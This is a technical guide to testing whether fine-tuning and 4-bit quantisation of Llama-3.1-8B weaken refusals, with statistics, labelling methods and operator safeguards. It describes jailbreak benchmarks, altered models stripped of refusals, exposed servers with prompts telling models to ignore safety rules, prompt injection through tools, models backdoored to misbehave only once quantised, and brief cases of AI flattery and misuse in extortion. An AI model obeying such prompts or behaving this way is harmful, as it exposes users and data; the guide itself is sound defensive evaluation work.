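1. Write a few hundred harmful requests in the style of its customers, including borderline ones, and collect the original Instruct model's refusals of them.
2. Add a similar number of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to block a device from the network, with helpful answers. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse anything that sounds suspicious.
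3. Train on these and the support chats in the same run. Rounding is more likely to erase a short extra round of refusal training added afterwards.
4. Add a safety prompt when the model is in use. The company can enforce this on its own server, but anyone who has a copy of the file can leave the prompt out.

"A few hundred" is a starting point, not a measured optimum. If the 16-bit model still complies too often, the next step is preference training. In *Q-resafe*, supervised training on good answers left the QLoRA model with an attack success rate of 26.9%, while DPO, a form of preference training, brought it down to 2.4% in about the same computing time. If the company does this before the merge, it needs no special quantiser and can check the repaired refusals at 16 bits before quantising.

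## Testing a quantised build against its original

The router company can't determine from published audits how its own build behaves, because each quantised file has its own rounding errors. It has to run its own comparison, which requires four builds, about 900 prompts and a reliable way to label the answers. One server can generate the answers overnight.

### Four builds

Comparing Meta's model with the finished Q4_K_M file would show whether refusal behaviour changed, but not which step changed it. Testing two further builds separates the effects of each step.

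| Build | Size, GiB | Compare with | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Instruct model, 16 bits | 15.0 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned, 16 bits | 15.0 | Original, 16 bits | The effect of fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuned, Q8_0 | 7.9 | Fine-tuned, 16 bits | How much labels change after very slight rounding |
| Fine-tuned, Q4_K_M | 4.6 | Fine-tuned, 16 bits | The effect of 4-bit rounding |

Suppose the four refusal rates are 92%, 84%, 84% and 81%. Fine-tuning then accounts for 8 of the 11 points lost and rounding for 3, so a larger file format could recover at most 3 points. Fine-tuning can do far more damage. When Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful examples, attack success rates reached 72 to 79%.

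The company should make all three fine-tuned files from the same 32-bit GGUF file with the same version of llama.cpp:

```bash
python3 convert_hf_to_gguf.py ./Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct/ --outtype bf16 --outfile original-bf16.gguf
./llama-quantize router-f32.gguf router-F16.gguf F16
./llama-quantize router-f32.gguf router-Q8_0.gguf Q8_0
./llama-quantize --imatrix router-imatrix.gguf router-f32.gguf router-Q4_K_M.gguf Q4_K_M
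```

A fifth build, the original model in Q4_K_M, would show whether fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to rounding. The result would be interesting for research, but the company does not need it to decide whether to use its own build.

### Checking the tokens and settings

All four builds must receive the same tokens. Each GGUF file has its own copy of the chat template, and templates can add text that the user never typed. In Kaya's study, Qwen2.5's template added a default system prompt and Llama's added the current date, so Llama's prompts would have changed from day to day. Kaya used one fixed date, sent prompts to the llama.cpp builds as token IDs instead of text, and checked that the server had processed as many tokens as it was sent.

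The company can do the same with `llama-server`. The `/apply-template` endpoint returns the finished prompt, `/tokenize` converts it to token IDs, and `/completion` accepts those IDs and returns the number it evaluated. Before the full run, someone should read a few finished prompts to check that each contains the intended system prompt once, a single start-of-text marker and, at the end, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If that last marker is missing, the model can refuse less often at any precision.

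The test should use the same system prompt as customers' conversations. The llama.cpp version, hardware, reply limit and precision of stored keys and values should also stay the same across builds. That precision matters a great deal for this model, because Xu and colleagues found that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they stored keys and values at 4 bits.

Batching, in which a server processes several requests together, can also change answers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that rounds activations as well as weights. Rearranging the batch changed 0.8 to 6.4% of multiple-choice answers, which was 57 to 119% as many as quantisation itself changed, depending on the model. With NF4, which rounds only the weights, rearranging the batch changed at most 0.4%.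 They found that rounding activations to 8 bits was enough to make answers depend on the batch. They didn't test GGUF, but some llama.cpp routines also round activations to 8 bits, so the company should send one request at a time. It should also set `cache_prompt` to false, because reusing earlier calculations can slightly alter the results.

As a last check, the company can run 100 prompts twice through the same build at temperature zero. Kaya got identical text every time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B five times at temperature zero in batches of 32, and all five answers matched for only 73.4% of prompts. If the company's two runs differ, it should find out why before comparing builds.

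### Choosing the prompts

Several published sets cover both sides of the test:

- AdvBench has 520 short, direct harmful instructions.
- HarmBench and SORRY-Bench cover more kinds of harm.
- WildJailbreak has harmful requests that use jailbreak tactics collected from real users, and 210 harmless requests in the same style.
- XSTest has 250 safe requests that sound alarming, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

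AdvBench is too easy to be the only test. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of its prompts at 16 bits. Rounding mostly flips uncertain answers, and a prompt set this easy produces few of them.

Uncertainty also varies by subject. Larsen ran 876 AdvBench and HarmBench prompts through Llama-3.1-8B 20 times each, at four temperatures, and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. By that standard, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Copyright requests are worth counting separately, since they may otherwise make up most of the changes.

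A reasonable harmful set would have about 240 requests from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, plus 240 from WildJailbreak. The harmless set could be the 250 safe requests in XSTest and the 210 in WildJailbreak. The company should add some requests about routers and networks that it kept out of the training and calibration data, and count those separately too.

Harmless prompts are worth including in the test because quantisation can change over-refusal a lot in a single model. Abbas and colleagues found that NF4 barely changed the average refusal rate on XSTest's safe requests across eight small models (18.6% before and 19.1% after), but the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

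### Why one changed answer proves little

A harmless change to the weights can make a model fulfil a request it previously refused. So if the 16-bit model refuses a request and the Q4_K_M build fulfils it, the difference doesn't by itself show that quantisation has weakened refusal.

Kaya demonstrated this with 8-bit builds, which predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. In the table, *churn* is the share of prompts whose label differs between two builds, in either direction. The *paired shift* is the percentage-point difference in the rate of harmful answers between two builds given the same prompts.

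| Model | 8-bit replies identical to 16-bit | 8-bit churn | 8-bit shift | 4-bit churn | 4-bit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

The 8-bit builds changed 3 to 10% of the labels, but none of their shifts was statistically significant. A slight change in the weights can alter an early token, which then changes the rest of the reply. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same share of changed labels, but only in Qwen2.5-3B did the changes mostly go one way. These figures come from the forced start, which makes many replies borderline, so plain requests will usually produce fewer changed labels.

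The company's Q8_0 build serves the same purpose as these 8-bit builds. If Q8_0 changes 6% of labels and Q4_K_M changes 8%, and neither shows a clear overall shift, most of the changed labels are little evidence of an effect from 4-bit rounding. Someone should still read the harmful answers, because a customer could receive one of them whatever the average rate.

### Paired shift and McNemar's test

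Let *b* be the number of prompts that only the 16-bit model fulfils, *c* the number that only the 4-bit build fulfils, and *n* the total. Then

churn = (*b* + *c*)/*n*

shift = (*c* − *b*)/*n*

McNemar's test asks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain. It ignores the prompts on which both builds got the same label. If rounding had no overall direction, each changed label would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

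*p* = 2 × P(*X* ≤ the smaller of *b* and *c*)

where *X* is the number of heads in *b* + *c* fair tosses.

Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts gives a worked example:

| | 4-bit build fulfils | 4-bit build doesn't fulfil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model fulfils | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| 16-bit model doesn't fulfil | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

The churn is 67/400, or 16.8%, and the shift is (13 − 54)/400, or −10.3 points. A fair coin would split 67 tosses this unevenly about once in 2 million attempts. The standard error of the shift is

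√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n* = √( 67 − 4.2 ) / 400 ≈ 0.020

so the 95% interval is about 4 points either side, from −14.1 to −6.4. Kaya's own interval, from repeatedly resampling the prompts, is −14.0 to −6.2. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would have widened it to almost 7 points either side.

A few lines of Python are enough:

```python
from math import sqrt
from scipy.stats import binomtest

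b, c, n = 54, 13, 400
print((c - b) / n)                                # shift: -0.1025
print(1.96 * sqrt(b + c - (b - c)**2 / n) / n)    # half-width of the interval: 0.039
print(binomtest(b, b + c, 0.5).pvalue)            # 4.5e-07
```

The company will run this test at least twice, once on the harmful prompts and once on the harmless ones, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Kaya used Holm's correction to account for this. With two tests, the smaller p-value has to be below 0.025, and if it is, the larger one has to be below 0.05.

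The company should also decide before the run which comparisons count, and retest any surprising result on new prompts. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original, with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0002. On 400 new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction.

### How many prompts

Each prompt contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the shift. If *d* is the churn and δ the shift, the variance of one contribution is *d* − δ², or roughly *d* when the shift is small. The standard error over *n* prompts is then about √(*d*/*n*). The formula for the smallest detectable change in quality uses the same standard error. Its factor of 2.8 is 1.96 (for the 5% level) plus 0.84 (for an 80% chance of detection). Solving it for the number of prompts gives

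*n* = 7.84 *d*/δ²

With 15% churn and a shift of 5 points, this gives 7.84 × 0.15/0.0025, or about 470 prompts. Smaller shifts need far more:

| Churn | 5-point shift | 3-point shift | 2-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 314 | 871 | 1,960 |
| 15% | 470 | 1,307 | 2,940 |
| 20% | 627 | 1,742 | 3,920 |

XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few to use alone. In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B, the labels for 29 of them (11.6%) changed. At that rate, a test with 250 prompts can reliably detect only a shift of 6 percentage points or more.

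A non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed. To claim that two builds behave alike, Kaya required the whole 90% interval of the shift to lie within 5 points of zero. With 470 prompts and 15% churn, that interval extends about 2.9 points either side, so the measured shift must be 2 points or less. Kaya's Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B complied 2.5 points more often and narrowly misses this standard, because its 90% interval, by the formula above, runs up to about 5.3.

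### Labelling the answers

Counting refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" is fast and free, but it can be badly wrong. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, a phrase search and a model judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart for the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B.

Abbas and colleagues compared several automatic methods with human labels on 90 answers to AdvBench requests. WildGuard and Llama Guard are models trained to classify answers.

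| Method | Target | Share found, % | Share of flagged answers that were correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 phrases, first 200 characters | Refusals | 33.3 | 68.2 |
| The same phrases, corrected | Refusals | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| WildGuard (86 answers) | Refusals | 95.2 | 83.3 |
| WildGuard (86 answers) | Harmful answers | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Harmful answers | 57.1 | 48.5 |

The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so these aren't typical error rates. The uncorrected search missed refusals from one model family because they used a curly apostrophe and the phrase list had a straight one. It also missed refusals that came after a long introduction.

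A refusal detector's errors distort the comparison most when they differ between builds. If a detector recognises 80% of refusals and wrongly flags 10% of other answers in both builds, a true 10-point fall in the refusal rate is measured as 7 points. But if the 4-bit build words its refusals differently and the detector recognises only 70% of them, the measured refusal rate falls from 66% to 58% even when both builds refuse 80% of requests.

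A model that stops refusing a request doesn't always give a harmful answer. Across eight models under 2 billion parameters, the refusal rate measured by the corrected phrase search was 4.7 points lower in NF4. After adjusting for the human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimated that harmful answers had risen by only 2.6 points. Their estimate assumes that the automatic methods' errors didn't change with numerical precision, and the team had too few human labels to test this well.

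The judge needs at least four labels: complied, partly complied, refused and incoherent. The last is needed because a broken build can look safe. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports a build of Gemma-7B that gave no unsafe answers to a set of English jailbreak prompts, but 99.8% of its answers were invalid.

Short reply limits can also make harm harder to judge. Kaya stopped replies at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies in the forced start reached that limit. Many opened like a refusal, began to comply and then broke off. The judge and the human labeller disagreed on 27.9% of cut-off replies, compared with 12.9% of complete ones. For that model, the judge found harm in 21.1% of replies and the human in 38.3%. A limit of 512 tokens is safer, with a separate count of the replies that still reach it.

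Judges also vary from run to run. Larsen ran a judge model at a temperature of 1 on sets of five identical answers to the same prompt. The judge gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, but only 1 of 643 with Llama-3.1-8B. The company should run its judge at a temperature of 0 and reuse the label whenever two builds produce identical text.

Some human labelling is still necessary, but Kaya's design keeps it manageable. A person labels every pair of answers on which the judge's labels differ, plus 25 random pairs that the judge called harmful in both builds and 25 that it called harmful in neither. The two answers appear in random order without the name of the build. Each pair counts for the number of pairs it represents, so if 25 of 375 unchanged pairs are in the sample, each counts 15 times. With 470 prompts and 15% churn, the person reads about 240 answers. Two people should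 label some of the same answers, because labellers can disagree even when they follow written rules. The two volunteers who did so for Abbas and colleagues agreed only moderately on whether an answer was a refusal.

### Sampling at the users' temperature

The effect of rounding is easier to detect at a temperature of zero, but customers will probably use the assistant at a higher temperature. Larsen measured how well one answer per prompt represents Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour by comparing that answer's label with the majority label from five runs at the same temperature.

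| Temperature | Agreement with one answer per prompt | Agreement with three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures are slightly too high, because the answers being checked also counted towards the majority. They still suggest that one answer per prompt is enough at temperature 0 and that at least five are needed at 0.7 or above.

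*TempQuant* (2026) points out that quantisation and temperature both alter the probabilities of the next token, so quantisation may also change how random the output is at a given temperature. The company should therefore run the 16-bit and Q4_K_M builds at the temperature and other sampling settings it will use. For the builds that Xu and colleagues checked, sampling at temperature 0.6 instead of zero changed the measured loss of refusals by less than 5 points, so a run at zero is a useful first test.

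Five answers to each of 470 prompts aren't 2,350 independent results, so the company should first calculate the share of answers that comply for each prompt in each build, then take the difference between the builds. The average of the 470 differences is the shift in compliance, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √470.

The number of prompts that produce at least one harmful answer also matters, because users can try again. If a build complies with a harmful prompt 20% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A quantised build can have the same average rate of harmful answers as the original but give them to more of the prompts.

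### The refusal-template index

Kadadekar proposes a cheaper screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index, based on how a build words its refusals. It compares four features with the same model's baseline:

- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings (their entropy)
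- the average length of a refusal

The index scales the size of each change to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted sum, with more weight on the features that tracked loss of refusal most closely in the audit. A score below 0.10 means low risk and 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. The share of its most common opening had fallen by 33.5 points, and its refusals were 68 tokens longer on average.

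All ten of the audit's hidden or nearly hidden dangers scored above 0.10. Of the 45 quantised builds, 23 scored below it, so under this rule their full safety tests could have waited. The result held when Kadadekar left out each build in turn and recalculated the weights. But the features and cut-offs came from the same 45 builds, and nobody has validated the index on an outside set. Even setting that aside, detecting ten out of ten is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of 72%.

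Seven of the ten dangerous builds used AWQ or GPTQ, and none of the ten was a Q4_K_M build. The index placed every AWQ and GPTQ build above the cut-off, including the harmless ones. If different software or a missing template caused those losses, the index may have detected the change of set-up. The index also has little to measure in a build that has stopped refusing. When Kadadekar applied it to published answers from two unrelated models, one of which refused nothing, the score was 0.0, in the low-risk band, with a warning that the data were missing.

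The screen saves little work, because the company has to generate answers to harmful prompts before it can calculate the index. The individual features are more useful for showing when the labels may be wrong. If refusals in the Q4_K_M build begin with new wording, a phrase search probably has a different error rate for that build, and a person needs to read more of its answers.

### Acting on the result

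The company should set its limits before it sees any results. For example, it could accept a build if the 90% interval for each shift lies within 5 points of zero, reject it if a harmful shift is significant and larger than 5 points, and treat anything else as inconclusive.

Llama-3.1-8B uses 775 MiB more memory at Q5_K_M than at Q4_K_M. At Q8_0 it uses 3,453 MiB more than at Q4_K_M, about as much as 27,600 tokens of conversation take up. Q8_0 with a context of 8,192 tokens needs about 9 GiB, which fits on a laptop with 16 GiB of memory.

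Q8_0 is a better choice than Q5_K_M for a refusal problem. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction. The largest change in judged refusal for Q5_K_M was 2.73 points, the same as for Q4_K_M, though Kadadekar calls Q5_K_M a "conservative review floor". Q5_K_M is worth trying mainly when Q8_0 is too big.

Any replacement build has new rounding errors and needs the full test. If the company tries several builds, it should check the one it chooses on fresh prompts, because a build may pass by luck.

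| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned 16-bit model refuses less than the original | Fine-tuning | Add refusals to the training data and train again; a larger format won't help |
| Q8_0 differs clearly from the fine-tuned 16-bit model | A fault in the conversion or test set-up | Compare tokens, settings and software versions, then rebuild |
| Quality fails only in Q4_K_M | 4-bit rounding | Try Q5_K_M (+775 MiB), then Q8_0 (+3,453 MiB) |
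| Refusal falls only in Q4_K_M | 4-bit rounding | Use Q8_0, or test Q5_K_M if memory is short |
| Over-refusal rises in the fine-tuned 16-bit model | Fine-tuning | Add harmless look-alikes with helpful answers to the training data |
| Over-refusal rises only in Q4_K_M | 4-bit rounding | Test Q5_K_M, then Q8_0 |
| The test is inconclusive | Too few prompts for the churn | Read the changed answers and add prompts using the formula; if that isn't practical, test Q8_0 and use it if it passes |
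| Every shift is within the limits | – | Use Q4_K_M, and repeat the test after any change to the file, template, software or settings |

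## Running a model without the provider's safeguards

Even if the router company's Q4_K_M build passes every test against the 16-bit original, it lacks the protections that a provider runs on its own servers.

### What a hosted service adds

Many large providers run classifiers alongside the main model, which are separate models that read users' messages, the main model's answers or both, and block text on forbidden subjects. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used classifiers on both inputs and outputs to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had tested an earlier version of these classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. They cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

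A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a crime spread over many innocent-looking requests, so providers also monitor accounts over time and close those that break the rules. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that someone had used Claude Code, its programming assistant, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The company banned the accounts and built a classifier to detect similar activity.

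Some providers give different users different levels of access. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme in which people verify their identity before using its models for security work that it would otherwise restrict.

A provider can also change or withdraw a hosted model after release. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it flatter users, and three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version without users having to do anything. If users had downloaded GPT-4o, the flattering version would have stayed on each computer until its owner replaced it.

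*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently. OpenAI's model card for its open gpt-oss models warns that the company cannot add protections or revoke access after release, and that businesses may need to build their own versions of the protections in OpenAI's hosted products.

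| Safeguard | Where it works | Local copy, 16 bits | Local copy, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Present | Present, sometimes altered by rounding |
| Input and output classifiers | Provider's servers | Absent | Absent |
| Usage monitoring | Provider's servers | Absent | Absent |
| Account bans | Provider's servers | Absent | Absent |
| Tiered access | Provider's servers | Absent | Absent |
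| Central patches and withdrawal | Provider's servers | Absent | Absent |

Quantisation affects only the first row. If a host's filter used to block certain harmful answers, a 16-bit copy run without that filter would give them as readily as a 4-bit one.

### What four bits add

Quantisation lets many more machines run a given model. A model with 32 billion weights needs about 64 GB of memory at 16 bits, more than any consumer graphics card has. In Q4_K_M it needs about 20 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, has about 744 billion weights. At 16 bits they take up 1,490 GB, so they need three servers with eight 80 GB cards each. At 4.9 bits per weight they take up about 456 GB and fit on one server.

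People who run their own models mostly choose 4-bit formats. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of Ollama servers that anyone on the internet can reach, found Q4_K_M on 48% of them. Four-bit formats made up 72% of the formats it observed, and 16-bit formats made up 19%.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much the missing safeguards matter depends on what open models can do. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

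The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from the outside companies that hosted the open models for the private tests, since a poorly configured host lowers a model's scores.

AISI published its own measurements of models' cyber-attack abilities in July 2026. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months.

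Refusals hardly hindered AISI's testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro declined a few of the short tasks but did them after a small number of repeat attempts.

These results don't show that the gap will keep closing. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded, and AISI doesn't claim to know whether open models will match them. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with AISI's American counterpart, placed Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, well below the newest closed ones. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits. By October the leading open model was GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on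 a separate cyber index at six to seven months.

Models of this size don't run on a laptop, even at 4 bits. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. If that still holds, a provider's safeguards delay unsupervised use of a given capability by only months on large servers and by up to about a year on a home computer.

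### Altered copies in circulation

Some people modify open-weight models so that they stop refusing, and share the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It also found 8,164 repositories with compressed copies of them, about 2.4 for every original. Other people had uploaded many of these copies to their own accounts, so taking down an original leaves those copies available. Of all the entries, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops.

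The counts probably include some duplicates, because they cover repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and some misclassifications, because GPT-5 sorted the repositories from 17,727 candidates. An earlier study, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), identified 8,608 repositories. More than half of the models were in GGUF, but the 16-bit and full-precision versions had the most downloads. Compression makes altered models easier to run, but many people evidently use them uncompressed.

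10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend altered models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because a tool for testing network security, for example, can be used by attackers or defenders. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the number of altered models rose sharply, and coincided with easier distribution through Ollama. This suggests that the number of applications depends more on how easy the models are to use than on how many exist, although the timing is weak evidence of a cause.

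Nobody has a good estimate of how many people use altered models, or for what. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported that a developer cannot monitor a model that runs offline on someone else's computer.

The practical risk for the router company is starting from an altered model by mistake. Many publishers use the model's name to advertise the alteration, but a merge of several people's fine-tunes can include an undisclosed altered one. The company can avoid this problem by starting from Meta's own files.

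### Model servers open to the internet

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and many people have done this, perhaps without realising that strangers can then connect. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, recorded 175,108 different Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

Far fewer were open at any one time. 36% of the servers appeared only once in the scans, and about 23,000 servers accounted for most of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 10,600 open servers in September 2025, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions. NewMaxx (2026), a technology blogger, cites an estimate of about 300,000 from the security company Cyera. These figures can't be combined because the methods differ too much.

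A stranger who finds an open server can use it to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense. The danger is greater if the model can call tools, because the stranger could then ask it to look up internal documents or customer records. Tool calling was available on 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS study. At least 201 servers had a standard system prompt with instructions to ignore the model's safety rules.

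Many servers use the same few model families and the same format, so SentinelLABS worries that one flaw in how Q4_K_M models handle certain text could affect them all. A flaw caused by rounding seems unlikely to spread that widely, since different publishers' Q4_K_M files of the same model are rarely identical. A flaw in the software that loads the files is a more realistic danger. Cyera disclosed one in May 2026 that let outsiders read parts of an Ollama server's memory, including system prompts, passwords for other services and other users' conversations.

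### Reasons to run a model locally

These risks have to be weighed against the advantages of running a model locally. A local model can keep the addresses and payment details in customers' messages on the router company's own server, whereas using a hosted model means sending them to another company, whose staff or software may inspect them for signs of abuse. Li and colleagues add that local models can respond faster, keep working during a network failure and help organisations comply with rules on where data may be stored.

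Running a model locally also lets a company control when it changes. OpenAI quickly withdrew a bad version of GPT-4o, and it could withdraw a version that a customer depends on just as quickly. A local build stays the same until its owner replaces it, so the company's test results remain valid as long as the file, software and settings don't change. The company also pays for computing rather than for each message, although a server that is idle most of the day can easily cost more than a hosted service.

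Some research is possible only with the weights. Kaya couldn't have reversed the signs of the rounding errors in a hosted model, and AISI says its own model transparency team needs open weights for some studies.

Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a gang of extortionists can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Both could be right about different defenders because, unlike Hugging Face, most hospitals don't have engineers who can deploy a new model during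 an attack.

This disagreement is mainly about the most capable models. An 8B support assistant gives an attacker little that isn't already available elsewhere, and keeping customers' data in-house is a strong reason to run it locally.

### What an operator can add

The router company can rebuild several of the provider's protections at modest cost. It controls the server and the website customers use to reach the model, so it can check messages, limit use and block accounts as a provider would.

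The closest substitute for a provider's classifiers is a guard model, which labels each request and answer as safe or unsafe. In the test by Abbas and colleagues, WildGuard caught about four in five harmful answers and did much better than Llama Guard 3 1B. WildGuard's roughly 7 billion weights take up 14.5 GB at 16 bits and about 4.4 GB in Q4_K_M. Llama Guard 3 1B needs at most about 3 GB at 16 bits. Rounding a guard's weights can also change its labels, so a 4-bit guard needs its own test.

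WildGuard's error rates would cause far more false alarms in customer support than in that test, because nearly all support answers are harmless. Its figures match 22 harmful answers found out of 27, with 6 false alarms among the other 59, or about 10%. Suppose the company's assistant writes 10,000 answers a day, of which 10 are harmful:

- the guard catches about 8 of the 10 harmful answers
- it also flags about 10% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or roughly 1,000

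Fewer than 1% of the guard's flags would be correct. The test answers were deliberately difficult, so the false-alarm rate on questions about cables should be much lower. But even with a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard would flag about 100 harmless answers for every 8 harmful ones. A mild response, such as offering to pass the customer to a member of staff, therefore makes more sense than a ban. The guard also has to check the whole answer before the customer sees it, which adds a short delay.

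For an assistant that can act, limits on its tools are more reliable than a guard. The warranty lookup should be able to read records but not change them, and the company's code should check that the serial number belongs to the customer who is logged in. Then, even if someone manipulates the model, it can't reveal another customer's details. One way to manipulate it is a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in a document or message that the model reads. The company should also block the server from opening connections to the internet, so that a manipulated model can't send data out.

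Access control takes two options when starting the server:

```bash
./llama-server -m router-Q4_K_M.gguf --host 127.0.0.1 --api-key-file keys.txt
```

The first option restricts the server to connections from the same machine, and the second requires a key from every program that connects. If the website runs on a different machine, the company can use a private network address and a firewall. Customers log in to the website and never connect to the model directly. The website can limit how many messages each account sends and suspend an account that misuses the assistant.

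Logs make monitoring possible, but they recreate some of the privacy problem that led the company to run a local model. The company could keep the full text of flagged conversations for, say, 30 days, and only counts and timings for the rest. Each entry should record which build and settings produced the answer, so that the company can later tell whether a bad answer came from the current file or the previous one.

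The company also needs to plan for updates, since no provider will install them. Ollama's developers fixed the memory flaw on 25 February 2026, almost ten weeks before Cyera disclosed it. NewMaxx points out that their release notes didn't describe the fix as a security update, so an operator who installed only security updates would have missed it. It is safer to update llama.cpp or Ollama regularly and run a short version of the build comparison after each update. Fixes to the model itself take more work, because if Meta releases a better version, the company has to fine-tune, merge, quantise and test again.

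Finally, a company should check where each file came from. A cryptographic hash, such as the one that `sha256sum` prints, is a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does. If it matches the code on the publisher's page, the download is intact, but the publisher may still be untrustworthy, and a GGUF file need not contain any record of its origin. Building the file from the developer's own weights is safest. A company that downloads a build instead should check who published it, which model and method they used, and what the chat template contains, because a template can add hidden instructions to every conversation. Li and colleagues warn that separately distributed adapters bring a similar risk, so a company that uses the `--lora` option should check the adapter file as well as the model.

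Someone can also build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after it is quantised, so the company needs to test the exact file it will run.

All these measures protect the operator's own customers and data, but an operator can remove them. A guard model on the router company's server can't stop a stranger from downloading the same weights and using them to write phishing messages.

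### Who is responsible under EU law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, which for Llama-3.1-8B is Meta. The duties include documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model normally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

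A LoRA fine-tune comes nowhere near that threshold. A common estimate of training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is

compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the router company makes three training passes over 10,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each, it processes 30 million tokens and uses at most 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1/170,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, it would have to train the whole model on about 5 trillion tokens.

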